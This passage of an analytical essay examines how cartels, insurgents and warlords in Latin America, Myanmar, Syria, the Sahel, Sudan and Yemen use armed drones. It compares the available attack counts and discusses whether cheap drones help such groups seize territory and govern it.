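The first series counts homemade bombs that were found, destroyed or set off, rather than attacks. A bomb that soldiers found in a shed therefore counts as much as one that fell on a house. The series comes from a slide in Gobierno de México's *Informe de Seguridad* (2023), which sorts the bombs into those on the ground, those in vehicles and those "para drones" (for drones). The drone group contains 605 of the 2,803 bombs recorded since December 2018. The 2023 figure runs to 21 August, not to the end of June.

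Six days after the government presented the slide, El Economista (2023) reported 605 attacks. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*, published in June 2025, also called them attacks and placed the 260 in the first half of the year. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* took the series from *Illicit Innovation*.

The 221 incidents come from *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026), a report from a research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. The report is based on public information, mainly from ACLED, a project that records violent events around the world. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), 27 of the incidents were fatal and 77 people died. In December 2026 Periódico Zócalo's *Narcodrones* credited what appear to be the same figures to Towson University.

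The two methods can give very different totals. Security forces in Chihuahua seized 91 bombs intended for drones over three days in January 2025, according to Norte Digital's *Guerra de drones en Chihuahua por el control del Triángulo Dorado*. Those seizures would add 91 to a count like the army's but nothing to a count of attacks. One incident can also involve several bombs. In March 2024, a cartel called La Nueva Familia Michoacana dropped more than 20 explosives in 15 recorded incidents over 72 hours.

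The count of 221 is probably too low, because many attacks hit remote villages that few journalists visit. CBS News' *Drug cartels are sharply increasing use of bomb-dropping drones* (2023) reports that residents of parts of Michoacán said drones bombed them almost daily. If they were right, attacks in Michoacán alone could exceed the five-year total within a year.

Other counts differ. The news service Border Report found 35 drone bombings in 2023 and 77 in 2024, according to Hoodline's *Cartel Drone War Creeps Into El Paso's Skies* (2025). The researcher Håvard Haugstvedt documented only 44 incidents between 2017 and 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026).

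| Source | Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government | December 2018 to August 2023 | 605 | bombs made for drones |
| Doctor and colleagues | 2021–2025 | 221 | publicly reported incidents |
| Border Report | 2023–2024 | 112 | drone bombings |
| Haugstvedt | 2017–2024 | 44 | documented incidents |

Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) counts more than a thousand drone attacks by combining government records with ACLED's data and consultants' estimates. It also describes all 221 incidents as lethal.

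The available figures don't clearly show whether attacks are still increasing. By September 2026 the government had released no newer national figures for explosive devices, according to Fortune's *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026). In October the defence secretary said that drone attacks had fallen, but Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* notes that he gave no number or period. Seizures have risen. The army seized 25 drones nationwide between 2019 and June 2023, but 66 in Sinaloa state alone between January 2025 and September 2026, according to Vanguardia's *Guerra de Chapitos y Mayos desborda uso de drones* (2026). The rise could mean that more drones are flying or that soldiers have become better at stopping them.

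### What the Mexican cartels fly

The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has used armed drones since at least 2020. CSIS reports that it has a unit called "Drone Operators" with its own insignia, and police raids have uncovered workshops where it modifies drones, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). FIU's *Ilicit Actors Use of Drones and Technology* reports that the Sinaloa Cartel also has a specialised drone unit.

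The usual weapon is a commercial quadcopter that hovers over its target and drops a grenade or a homemade bomb. The Jalisco cartel has also built systems that drop several bombs from one drone, flown FPV drones and experimented with fibre-optic control. A video from April 2025 appears to show the first FPV attack by a cartel, though the drone failed to complete its mission.

These weapons are cheap. In 2023 a simple drone cost less than 700 pesos (about $40) in Mexico, and industrial models that could fly for up to 40 minutes started at 100,000 pesos (about $6,000), according to El Economista. Doctor and colleagues link the Jalisco cartel to 42 incidents in five years. If the cartel had lost a $6,000 drone in every one, it would have spent about $250,000. Even if it carried out ten times as many attacks, the total would be about $2.5 million, or $500,000 a year.

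The cartels could evidently afford larger drone forces. CSIS describes a photograph of a man from one Sinaloa faction carrying a jammer that sells for about $100,000, the price of 16 of the industrial drones.

Wealth is also a poor guide to which group attacks most. The Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels were the most influential of the designated Mexican groups in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But the much smaller Nueva Familia Michoacana has 28 recorded incidents, two-thirds as many as Jalisco. All the other groups that Doctor and colleagues could identify, including Sinaloa, have at most 15 between them. This ranking is uncertain because nobody has established who carried out another 136 incidents, and the seizures in Sinaloa suggest that the factions fighting there have plenty of drones.

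La Nueva Familia Michoacana's recorded incidents also changed too quickly for money to explain, rising from 6 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, then falling to 2 in 2025. A cartel's income is unlikely to triple in one year and fall by nine-tenths in the next. The group more likely needed drones for a particular fight, or lost the people who flew them.

### Villages, rivals and police

Cartels most often aim their drones at civilians, village defence forces and rival groups. In 2023 La Familia Michoacana was fighting a gang called Los Tlacos for territory in the mountains of Guerrero. From May that year, attackers repeatedly bombed a village there called Nuevo Poblado El Caracol and fired heavy guns at it. Two men died and about 600 people fled for some days, El Economista reported. Most of the houses had sheet-metal roofs, so those who stayed sheltered in the village's few concrete rooms.

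The Jalisco cartel did something similar on a larger scale in Michoacán. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* reports that the cartel bombed rural areas so heavily that tens of thousands of people left. Many of them had ties to its enemy, Cárteles Unidos, and the cartel found it easier to drive them out than to get them to obey.

In Schelling's terms, driving people out is brute force. It gives the cartel land but no one to extort. Haugstvedt argues that cartels also use drones for coercion, in campaigns that resemble strategic bombing on a small scale. Neighbouring villages can see what happened to El Caracol, so a cartel may need fewer bombs to make them obey.

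The cartels have achieved this with few drone deaths. Mexico had 2,462 murders in July 2023, or about 79 a day, according to the same government report as the bomb figures. Doctor and colleagues counted roughly as many drone deaths in five years as there were murders on an average day that month.

Attacks on police and soldiers are less common but seem to be increasing. KEDT (2026) reports that a drone wounded two police officers in Aguililla, Michoacán, in 2021. In August 2024 the army admitted for the first time that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers, according to ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed*. In February 2025 a drone bombing in Chihuahua wounded a general, two other soldiers and a state police officer.

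In October 2025 three drones packed with nails and metal fragments exploded at a prosecutor's office in Tijuana. They targeted an anti-kidnapping unit and damaged six cars, according to Military Times' *How cartels are adopting drone tactics from Ukraine* (2025). Nobody died. Brookings blames the Jalisco cartel and points out that the attack showed it could reach a heavily protected building. That reach might well matter more than the damage to a prosecutor deciding whether to pursue a case.

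Drones have not obviously replaced gunmen. Brookings forecasts that cartels will eventually need far fewer hitmen and lookouts, and asks what tens of thousands of laid-off criminals would do. But in El Caracol, the attackers brought guns as well as drones, and holding a village after its residents have fled still takes people.

### Colombia, Brazil and Haiti

Colombia's armed groups started later. The country reported its first death from a drone attack, a 10-year-old boy, in July 2024. In the first five months of 2025, drones killed at least 11 people, according to ACLED figures cited by CSIS. The National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group that had begun an offensive in the Catatumbo region, carried out most of the attacks. More than 54,000 people fled the fighting there, though drones were only one reason.

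In June 2025 a faction that uses the name of the disbanded FARC guerrillas warned residents of two provinces to keep away from military bases and police stations, which it planned to attack with drones. This is closer to coercion than the bombing in Michoacán, because the group told people what to do and what would happen if they did not. It could control where civilians went without hitting any of them.

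CSIS warned the same month that drones could threaten the helicopters that Latin American armies use to reach remote areas. In August, 13 Colombian police officers died when their helicopter came down in Antioquia during an operation against coca crops. The government blamed a drone attack by FARC dissidents. If that is correct, an armed group used a cheap weapon to destroy the kind of aircraft that Sandline could not deliver to a paying government in 1997.

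Brazil's gangs have used drones against the police too. In October 2025, about 2,500 police officers and soldiers raided neighbourhoods in Rio de Janeiro controlled by the Comando Vermelho, one of the country's largest gangs. *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) cites footage of a bomb falling towards the police and soldiers. The raid went ahead anyway, and more than 120 people died, only a few of them police officers. Drones can empty a village in Guerrero, but they did little to stop a force of this size.

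In Haiti, a weak government turned to drones first. CSIS cites reports that government drones caused 80 casualties in one day, though nobody could confirm how many of the casualties were gang members. *Drones Fuel Criminal Arms Race in Latin America* (Jaramillo 2025) reports that the gang leader Jimmy Chérizier, who had survived a raid on his territory in March 2025, threatened to use explosive drones "to kill anyone in the country". A government that uses a weapon its enemies can also buy may lead them to use it too.

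### What governments have tried

Mexico has mostly relied on the law. A bill the president sent to Congress in 2023 proposed up to 53 years in prison for drone attacks, and FIU's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Policies and Efforts* lists 53-year sentences among the country's reforms. Owners also have to register any drone heavier than 250 grams, but this is unlikely to deter a cartel that already murders people. García Harfuch, Mexico's security secretary, rejected tighter rules on buying drones in September 2026. Specialists quoted in Rodríguez's *México, sin tecnología para atacar narcodrones* (2026) complain that the state has neither stopped the unrestricted sale of drones nor acquired the tools to bring them down.

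CSIS points out that jamming across a whole countryside would cost too much, disrupt civilian communications and interfere with air travel. Governments therefore tend to protect particular sites, which doesn't help villagers whom a cartel wants to drive out. Colombia bought $25 million worth of equipment for its military bases and has since planned a national "shield" costing $1.7 billion. Brazil has put radar and jammers around important infrastructure.

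CSIS recommends targeting the suppliers instead, because criminal groups do not make their own drones. The Chinese company DJI has about 70 per cent of the world market for commercial drones. But investigators know little about where the cartels buy theirs, and a single vanload could replace every drone the Jalisco cartel used in its 42 recorded attacks.

### How skill travels

The most alarming claim about skill is that cartel members joined Ukraine's International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones. The claim appears to rest on one report in the specialist newsletter Intelligence Online. In *Intelligence Report Suggests Cartel Members Enlisted in Ukraine to Learn Drone Warfare*, a blog post relaying that report, Socalj (2025) writes that Mexico's intelligence agency sent its Ukrainian counterpart a confidential memo about Mexican volunteers it found suspicious.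 Some reportedly had cartel links and had come through private military companies.

Ukrainian investigators looked into a suspicion that cartel members had joined the International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. By November 2025, Military Times was describing cartel members as having joined, without mentioning that this was a suspicion. The story is plausible, since the Legion took volunteers from many countries and FPV training is valuable. But the memo that recorded the suspicion is not evidence that anyone came home and flew drones for a cartel.

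The training could not have started the cartels' drone campaigns in any case. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that cartel drone use in Mexico grew before the reports about Ukraine. The army counted more than 100 drone bombs in 2021, the year before Ukraine set up the Legion.

The evidence for hired experts is even weaker. Small Wars Journal mentions that US border agents caught a former fighter from Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, trying to enter the country with a drone. He may have had nothing to do with a cartel.

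The evidence that cartels copy bombs from the internet is stronger than the memo about volunteers, because soldiers had recovered the bombs. When the army presented its bomb figures in 2023, the defence secretary said that they were homemade, followed online tutorials and often failed to explode. Cartels also teach one another. InSight Crime, which studies organised crime in the region, found that the Jalisco cartel had shared drones with La Familia Michoacana and trained its members, according to El Economista. La Familia Michoacana now ranks second in the count of attacks.

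No public account of a seized cartel drone appears to describe AI guidance. García Harfuch said in September 2026 that the authorities had found only "very, very commercial" drones and no military ones, according to Cuarto Poder's *Drones asegurados son de uso comercial* (2026). *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* likewise concludes that the cartels have so far acquired "human skill, not AI knowledge".

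Ordinary software has still helped them. A shop-bought quadcopter stabilises itself and sends live video to a phone, so flying it takes little of the skill that an FPV pilot has to learn. The skill threshold for dropping a grenade on a roof had largely disappeared before AI guidance reached the front in Ukraine.

### Why they have stopped at cheap drones

A faction that can buy a $100,000 jammer could also afford a Shahed drone at the roughly $70,000 that Russia pays, if anyone would sell it one. But the cartels still mostly drop grenades from quadcopters, at least five years after they started doing so.

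Brookings argues that precision is still difficult for criminal groups but unnecessary, because a cheap drone can simply crash into a car or a rival's drug lab. They also don't need a better weapon to attack a village with sheet-metal roofs and no jammers. Cartels behave more like businesses than armies, according to researchers cited by Small Wars Journal, so they have little reason to pay for force that brings in no extra revenue.

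If this is right, the cartels' modest arsenals are not evidence of a threshold. Force could be available in small increments, with each cartel buying only as much as it wants. We should then see cartels upgrade when their enemies do, and there are some signs of this. Latin Times' *Trump Administration Weighs Drone Strikes on Mexican Cartels* reports that cartels have been buying jammers to protect themselves from rivals. The Jalisco cartel has also experimented with fibre-optic drones, which jammers cannot stop.

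A lack of skill would imply a real threshold. The failed FPV attack in April 2025 and the army's reports of bombs that did not explode both suggest that cartels lack skill. If money were enough, a cartel with a dedicated unit, workshops and five years of practice might be expected to do better. But cartels can master difficult engineering when it is profitable. War on the Rocks describes underwater drones in Colombia as an innovation of the region's own criminal networks. Thousands of people have also learned to fly FPV drones in Ukraine and Russia, and some will want work when the war ends. A lack of skill therefore looks more likely to delay cartels than to permanently stop them from using FPV drones well. Long-range attacks on defended targets would be harder because they need planners and intelligence.

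Mexican cartels clearly had the means to attack US personnel at the border with drones in 2025, and fear best explains why they held back. Early that year they were flying hundreds of drones a day there, mostly to watch border agents, according to ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. Adding a grenade to one of these drones would cost very little. Yet ODNI's evidence that cartel leaders had authorised attacks on US personnel was a single uncorroborated report. In July 2025 a US homeland security official told the Senate that such attacks were "only a matter of time", according to Mexico News Daily's *US official claims cartels are conducting thousands of drone ops*.

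The cartels have good reason to be careful. In 2025 the United States designated six Mexican cartels as terrorist organisations, and President Trump has repeatedly threatened military action against them. Killing American agents would give him a reason to carry out the threat. Fear of this kind acts as a ceiling rather than a threshold, because a group can buy more force but would lose more than it gained by using it. A cheaper or smarter drone does not raise that ceiling, although an untraceable one might.

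Fear is a much less convincing explanation inside Mexico, where cartels have bombed soldiers and a prosecutor's office. The main reason they haven't bought better weapons there is that they haven't needed them. A lack of skill probably explains why FPV and fibre-optic drones remain rare even in fights where they would be useful. The Sinaloa Cartel's internal war may be the best place to tell whether need or skill is the limit, since both factions have money, drones and a strong reason to outdo each other. If each faction sticks to quadcopters even as its rival buys jammers, a lack of need will no longer explain it.

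## Whether insurgents and warlords turn drones into rule

A warlord is a leader who rules territory through a personal armed force, funded by what the territory yields or by a patron. Most insurgents and warlords need villagers to stay, because if everyone flees there is hardly anyone left to tax. A cartel, by contrast, can profit from a village it has emptied, since it may only want the road or the land.

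### Why a group that can strike may be unable to govern

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that control in a civil war depends on information from civilians. An armed group has to find out who is helping its enemy, but usually only the neighbours know, and they will talk only if the group can protect them from revenge. A group whose men are in the village every night can punish the people who actually defied it, so everyone else learns that obedience is safe. If the group can reach the village only from a distance, it has few informants and tends to hit people more or less at random. Obedience then protects nobody, and Kalyvas expected villagers to switch to the other side if it could shelter them.

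Others dispute that last step. Jason Lyall found in 2009 that after Russian artillery shelled Chechen villages, apparently at random, fewer insurgent attacks came from those villages than from similar ones that were not shelled. Random violence may therefore suppress resistance, but his result does not show that it can make people pay taxes.

A drone can film a man leaving a house at night, but the footage doesn't show whether he is an informer or is fetching a midwife. Software that tracks faces and vehicles might help explain such footage, but mostly for whoever already has identity records to compare it with.

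The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains why some armed men govern. It contrasts roving bandits, who steal everything and leave, with stationary bandits, who keep other thieves out and take a regular share. If a valley produces $10 million a year, a gang that steals it all gets $10 million once, because nobody plants afterwards. A ruler who takes 30 per cent gets $3 million a year for as long as his rule lasts. If his chance of keeping the valley from one year to the next is p, he can expect 3/(1 − p) million dollars in total, which exceeds the $10 million from looting only when p is above 0.7. Drones can raise p by helping him defend the valley, but his rivals' drones lower it.

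In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly compared European kings to racketeers and described how this kind of extortion grew into government. Kings needed money to win wars, and collecting it took officials, courts and bargains with the people who had it. Tilly thought many newer states had turned out differently because foreign powers supplied their armies, so their rulers never had to strike those bargains. By the same reasoning, rebel leaders need a tax office if they buy drones with tax revenue, but not if a foreign government supplies the drones.

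The table compares five groups on where they got their drones, what the drones did in battle, how their enemies adapted, and whether the groups then gained territory and revenue.

| Group | Source of drones | Effect in battle | Enemy's adaptation | Territory and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar's resistance | Chinese shops | helped to take nearly 100 towns | jammers, its own drones, conscripts, Chinese border controls | kept most of the land; mines and local taxes |
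| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, Syria | own workshops, reported Ukrainian help | helped to break the front | collapsed first | the whole state |
| JNIM, the Sahel | Chinese shops | supports raids on outposts | Turkish drones | rural control that began before its drones |
| Rapid Support Forces, Sudan | mainly the United Arab Emirates | strikes far behind the front | drones from its own patrons | much of Darfur; gold |
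| Houthis, Yemen | Iranian designs and parts | strikes on other countries and ships | air defence, bombing | the capital, which it took before it had long-range drones |

### Myanmar's early lead

Myanmar's military seized power on 1 February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters. New armed groups, many of them called People's Defence Forces, then joined a war that ethnic armies near the borders had been fighting for decades. Arnold's *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* (2026) puts the military at 350,000 people, with jets, artillery and the country's oil and gas revenue. Some of the new groups had hardly any rifles.

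Rebels in Myanmar could, however, buy drones online. People there already used Chinese agricultural drones, large machines with six rotors, and the rebels loaded them with mortar rounds. An agricultural drone cost about $3,000 in 2023, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025). The rebels also bought small quadcopters, and they brought both kinds of drone across the Chinese and Thai borders. They posted videos of their attacks, which encouraged donations that could help pay for more attacks.

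By July 2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups in over 600 places. The true number is higher, because ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single strike and leaves out drones used during ground battles.

For the first two years, these drones won the rebels little territory that the army wanted to keep. The new groups bombed checkpoints and outposts, and the army, stretched thin, gave up parts of the countryside and held the towns. The rebels lacked ammunition, mortars and anyone who could combine hundreds of local units into one force.

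On 27 October 2023 three experienced ethnic armies, which had mostly kept to ceasefires since the coup, attacked together in northern Shan State. They had been buying drones in bulk from Chinese retailers for months, and fighters from the newer groups brought two years of experience in using them. Arnold estimates that their drones dropped more than 20,000 bombs in this campaign, known as Operation 1027. The bombs wore down garrisons while infantry cut them off, and the armies used artillery from captured bases to attack the next ones. Other groups joined in, and by the end of 2024 the resistance held more than 40 per cent of the country.

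The number of drones and the organisations using them had changed since 2021, but the type of drone had barely changed. Operation 1027 therefore supports both the view that force grows with each drone added and the view that a group must first reach a certain level of organisation. Drones don't explain all of the operation's gains, since three years of attrition had already weakened the army.

Two smaller battles show how much the drones' contribution varied. ACLED reports that rebels used drones to take the town of Shadaw, in Kayah state, without a firefight or a casualty. At Falam, in Chin state, the besieged garrison kept its jammers running, and the attackers captured the base with small arms.

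Attacks far from the front took much more preparation. In November 2024 rebels sent 24 drones against an airbase and an army base at Meiktila, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. They had planned for nearly a year and lost a dozen drones in the trials and the attack.

### How the army caught up

The army began by copying the rebels. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China, and that July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare to train field units. Even at $6,250 each, the highest price ACLED gives for this kind of drone, 3,000 would have cost $18.75 million. A government can place an order that size at once, whereas the rebels had to raise money donation by donation.

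Myanmar's military also put better jammers in almost all its major bases. They block four frequency channels at up to a kilometre, and most rebel drones use only three. One small group in the Sagaing region went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers, about as many FPV drones as a Ukrainian brigade needs every two hours.

The army then tried to cut off the rebels' supplies. In September 2024 it asked China to stop exports of drone parts to the resistance, and China began clamping down in November. The price of an agricultural drone roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, partly because of border closures and a weaker currency. Su Mon Thant (2026), in *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*, reports that the price of a drone that rebels build themselves rose from $500 to $6,000, presumably because this is a different kind of machine, and that resistance groups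 cannot buy batteries. The battery shortage matters more than either price rise. China had in effect restored a threshold that its own shops had removed, since a group without batteries cannot fly drones however much money it has.

Conscription and air strikes, as well as drones, seem to have helped Myanmar's army win back the initiative. The army began conscripting men in February 2024, and more than 60,000 joined, according to the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*. It also flew 1,134 air strikes in the first five months of 2025, up from 640 in the same months of 2024 and 197 in 2023. Ko Kaung, a rebel battalion commander, told the BBC that the army was now ahead in drones, but he still named conscription as his main difficulty on the battlefield, as Sommerville reports in *Inside Myanmar, rebels are losing ground as military forces men into army*.

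The army has also regained only a small part of the territory it lost. ISP-Myanmar's *Nine Percent of Lost Territories Recaptured by the MAF* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the army had regained 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, three of them through Chinese mediation, but less than a tenth of the lost land. ISP-Myanmar's *Resistance Forces’ Control Areas Expanded After Operation 1027* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the country was still outside the army's control in May.

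Both the army and resistance forces made gains in Myanmar in November 2026. State media said the army had captured a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south, according to ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026). Resistance officials told Karen News that the army turned to FPV drones near the Thai border after heavy infantry losses, and after stray shells landed in Thailand and drew a warning from Bangkok (*Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses*, 2026). Later that month, Kachin rebels took an outpost in northern Shan State and cut an army supply route, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026).

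Neither side in Myanmar easily governs what it captures. ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026) says the army has not fully restored its administration in the towns it retook. Rebel administrations face air strikes on clinics, schools and markets. It costs much less to stop an enemy from running a school than to run one, and drones have made this kind of disruption cheaper for both sides.

Some rebels do have revenue. The Kachin Independence Army draws money from mining areas, and two of the three armies behind Operation 1027 have expanded mining to cover their war costs since then. This is close to Tilly's sequence, in which war creates a need for money and that need creates an interest in territory. But these groups had ruled people for years before they bought drones. Rival newer groups in central Myanmar have fought one another over a crude oil site.

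### Syria and the Sahel

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group, had also governed before its drones mattered. From 2017 it ran much of Idlib province, in north-western Syria, through a civilian administration that collected taxes and customs duties. Paterson and Khalil (2026) report in *The ungoverned sky* that HTS had a drone unit and its own factories, which made some parts on 3D printers. Ukrainian drone operators reportedly helped the group too.

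HTS attacked on 27 November 2024. It took Aleppo within days, and the regime had no time to adapt before President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December. Paterson and Khalil think drones played an important role, which is plausible for the first breakthrough. Drones can hardly explain the rest, because many of Assad's units left their positions without much of a fight. His allies could also give him less help, since Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah in Lebanon. In a civil war, as in a coup, soldiers try to end up on the winning side, so a modest advantage at Aleppo could have been enough to bring down the government in Damascus.

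The group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president in January 2025. HTS could start governing quickly after its victory because it already had officials, courts and a budget. However, its government is not the only force in Syria with drones. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025) lists Syria among at least 17 countries where armed groups operated drones that year.

Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel, buys cheap Chinese drones and attaches grenades or small mortar shells. According to the Egmont Institute brief, JNIM used FPV drones in Burkina Faso in February 2025 to drop explosives packed into plastic water bottles. The governments it fights have Turkish TB2 drones, which carry far more and fly for much longer.

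JNIM has used drones in more than 100 violent incidents in three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). That is about three a month across several countries, but the number is growing. ADF Magazine reports that insurgents across Africa carried out nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, and that JNIM and a separatist group in northern Mali were responsible for over half.

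JNIM's power over civilians still comes mainly from men with guns. It taxed villages and herders long before it flew armed drones. In September 2025 it declared a blockade on fuel going to Bamako, Mali's capital, and its fighters burned tanker trucks on the roads. The shortage led the government to close schools for two weeks. Drones could help sustain such a blockade by finding convoys, but the group needed men at the roadside to decide which trucks could pass.

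Elsewhere in the region, Islamic State West Africa Province uses offline AI tools that help its drones evade detection and jamming, according to a UN report that the Egmont Institute cites. These tools could be guidance software on the drone or a chatbot that advises the people building it. A chatbot would reduce the skill needed to build the drone, but how easily the drone could be jammed would still depend on its design.

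### Sudan and Yemen, where a state supplies the drones

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) are the closest of the five to a warlord's army. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, made money from gold and from sending fighters to the war in Yemen. His force began fighting Sudan's army in April 2023.

Dagalo's own money clearly paid for fighters and vehicles, but it is much less clear that it paid for the drones. The United Arab Emirates provided Chinese-made attack drones and Serbian-made quadcopters that drop mortar rounds, according to the Egmont Institute brief, though the Emirates deny arming the RSF. A Russian company also sold drones to the RSF before switching sides in 2024, according to Lawfare, so money alone may have bought some. The gold does not give Dagalo much independence, because most of Sudan's gold exports go to the Emirates.

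The RSF also got skilled operators from abroad. The US Treasury said in December 2025 that a network of recruiters had supplied it with former Colombian soldiers, some of them as drone pilots. This is evidence against a strict skill threshold, since the pilots could evidently be hired, but hiring them required an international network as well as wages.

By early 2025 the army was winning, and in March it retook Khartoum. In May, RSF drones began hitting Port Sudan, the army's temporary capital, hundreds of kilometres from the front. Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* argues that such attacks can keep a weaker side in a war by doing enough damage to prevent a decisive defeat. The army has patrons too, and gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's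 war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025. Deaths rose by 600 per cent and attacks by 81 per cent, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people as in 2024. The UN's human rights chief counted more than 1,000 civilian deaths from drones between January and May 2026.

The RSF did gain territory. In October 2025 it captured El Fasher, the army's last major city in Darfur, but only after besieging it for about 18 months. In one attack there, RSF drones killed at least 57 people in a shelter for displaced families. The RSF had announced a rival government earlier that year. Because it has gold and a foreign patron, it depends less on the consent of the people it rules than a group living on their taxes would, roughly as Tilly would have predicted.

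The Houthis captured Sanaa, Yemen's capital, in 2014, before they had long-range drones. They pay their fighters and officials with taxes and customs duties from the area they rule. Their long-range weapons depended on Iran's help, although Paterson and Khalil report that the Houthis have tried to build hydrogen-powered drones.

It is sometimes unclear who was behind an attack claimed by the Houthis. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles struck Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq, briefly stopping about 5 per cent of the world's oil supply. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but most Western analysts assumed some Iranian involvement (Moreland, *Rogues with Robots*, 2025). In a well-known Red Sea attack in December 2023, the two commercial ships that were damaged were hit by ballistic missiles rather than drones. An ordinary armed group could not buy such missiles at any price.

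These weapons did not win the Houthis much new land. They spent the two years to early 2022 trying and failing to take Marib, a city in an oil and gas region. Saudi aircraft bombed their columns, and fighters backed by the Emirates pushed them back. But Houthi drones and missiles could still reach Saudi and Emirati cities, which gave both countries a reason to want the war over, and a truce followed in April 2022. Strikes abroad may therefore have helped the Houthis keep the territory they ruled. Other groups now look to the Houthis for help, and ADF Magazine reports that two Somali jihadist groups are working with them to develop drones.

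M23, a rebel group in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, gives a rough idea of how much a sponsor adds. Its uprising of 2012 and 2013 had no air support and failed. In early 2025, with the help of Rwandan drone strikes, it captured Goma and Bukavu, the region's two largest cities. Lawfare concludes that drones were making the difference. UN experts say Rwanda also sent thousands of soldiers, so the comparison reflects Rwanda's support as a whole more than the effect of drones.

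### What the data on armed groups show

The best statistical study of who adopts drones is Chávez and Swed's *The empirical determinants of violent nonstate actor drone adoption*, which covers 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019. They found that Iranian sponsorship, drug trafficking and frequent attacks all predicted adoption, but ties to other groups were the strongest predictor they tested. This suggests that groups learn from one another, as La Familia Michoacana apparently did from the Jalisco cartel, but it could also mean that groups with many allies are stronger in other ways.

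State sponsorship mattered most at the start. Hezbollah and Hamas, both with Iranian help, were among the first armed groups to use drones, and others followed with commercial models. In *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, Chávez and Swed date the wider spread to about 2013, when commercial drones improved quickly.

Counts of armed groups with drones vary widely. *Non-state armed groups in the sky* (Clausen 2024) put the number at over 65 in April 2024. ACLED counted 469 that had used drones in attacks in the five years to 2025, 58 of them for the first time that year. Excluding those 58 leaves 411 by the end of 2024, so most of the difference must come from how each source counts. Myanmar alone has more than 3,300 armed groups, many of them tiny.

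Fewer groups may have joined ACLED's count in 2025 than in a typical year between 2021 and 2024, although ACLED calls the increase since 2020 exponential. The count gained 58 groups in 2025, compared with an average of about 103 a year if the 411 earlier groups all started in those four years. Some of the 411 may have started before 2021, which would make the slowdown smaller.

None of these counts shows whether drones change who wins. A good test would compare similar rebellions with and without drones, and separate the effect of the drones from that of the sponsors, money and allies that tend to come with them. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull note that African officers and rebel leaders widely believe combat drones are changing the balance between states and insurgents. African governments are buying drones rapidly, which shows how strong that belief is but is not evidence that it is correct.

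If drones mostly prolong wars, as Lawfare and the Arab Center Washington DC both suggest, Olson's argument implies worse government while the fighting lasts, because a leader who expects to lose a valley within two years has little reason to leave its farmers anything.

### Fewer followers or better-equipped ones

The biggest users of drones among these cases have been adding men. UN experts estimated in 2024 that the Houthis had 350,000 fighters, up from 30,000 in 2015. Myanmar's army conscripted tens of thousands while buying thousands of drones. These increases show that neither leadership thought it could manage with fewer men, but they do not prove that drones save no labour, because both were fighting large wars and might have wanted even more men without drones.

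Most of a warlord's men do work that drones can't. Suppose he has 500 men, and 100 raid and fight while the other 400 guard checkpoints, collect taxes and watch the population. If drones let him halve the raiding force, he still needs 450. These numbers are invented, but the reduction is small whenever fighters are a small share of the force. A leader who only wants to loot, or to stop someone else from governing, could cut far more because he needs hardly any of the 400.

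Drones also change which followers matter. In Myanmar, decentralised drone units fragmented the resistance's command structures and made large operations harder to coordinate, according to the Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar*. A crew that can raise donations by posting videos depends less on a commander than a rifleman who waits for his pay does. The study also finds that drone warfare has opened new roles for women and young people, so a leader can recruit from more of the population.

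So far, leaders who want to rule still need about as many followers as before, with better equipment and a few specialists who are hard to replace. Drones most clearly reduce a leader's need for consent. If a foreign state supplies his drones, he can keep fighting after the people he taxes stop supporting him, as long as the supply continues.

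## Whether companies and rich individuals can buy armed force

Large companies and billionaires, unlike warlords and insurgents, don't have to find money before they can buy drones, yet hardly any of them has an armed force. If anyone can now buy force by the unit, we need to explain why so few of them have done so.

A rich person can own a company that sells weapons to governments, be paid by a government to use force on its behalf, or command armed people or machines for his own purposes. Only the last of these gives him coercive power of his own, but most writing about billionaires and drones is about owners of arms companies.

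### Selling weapons to governments

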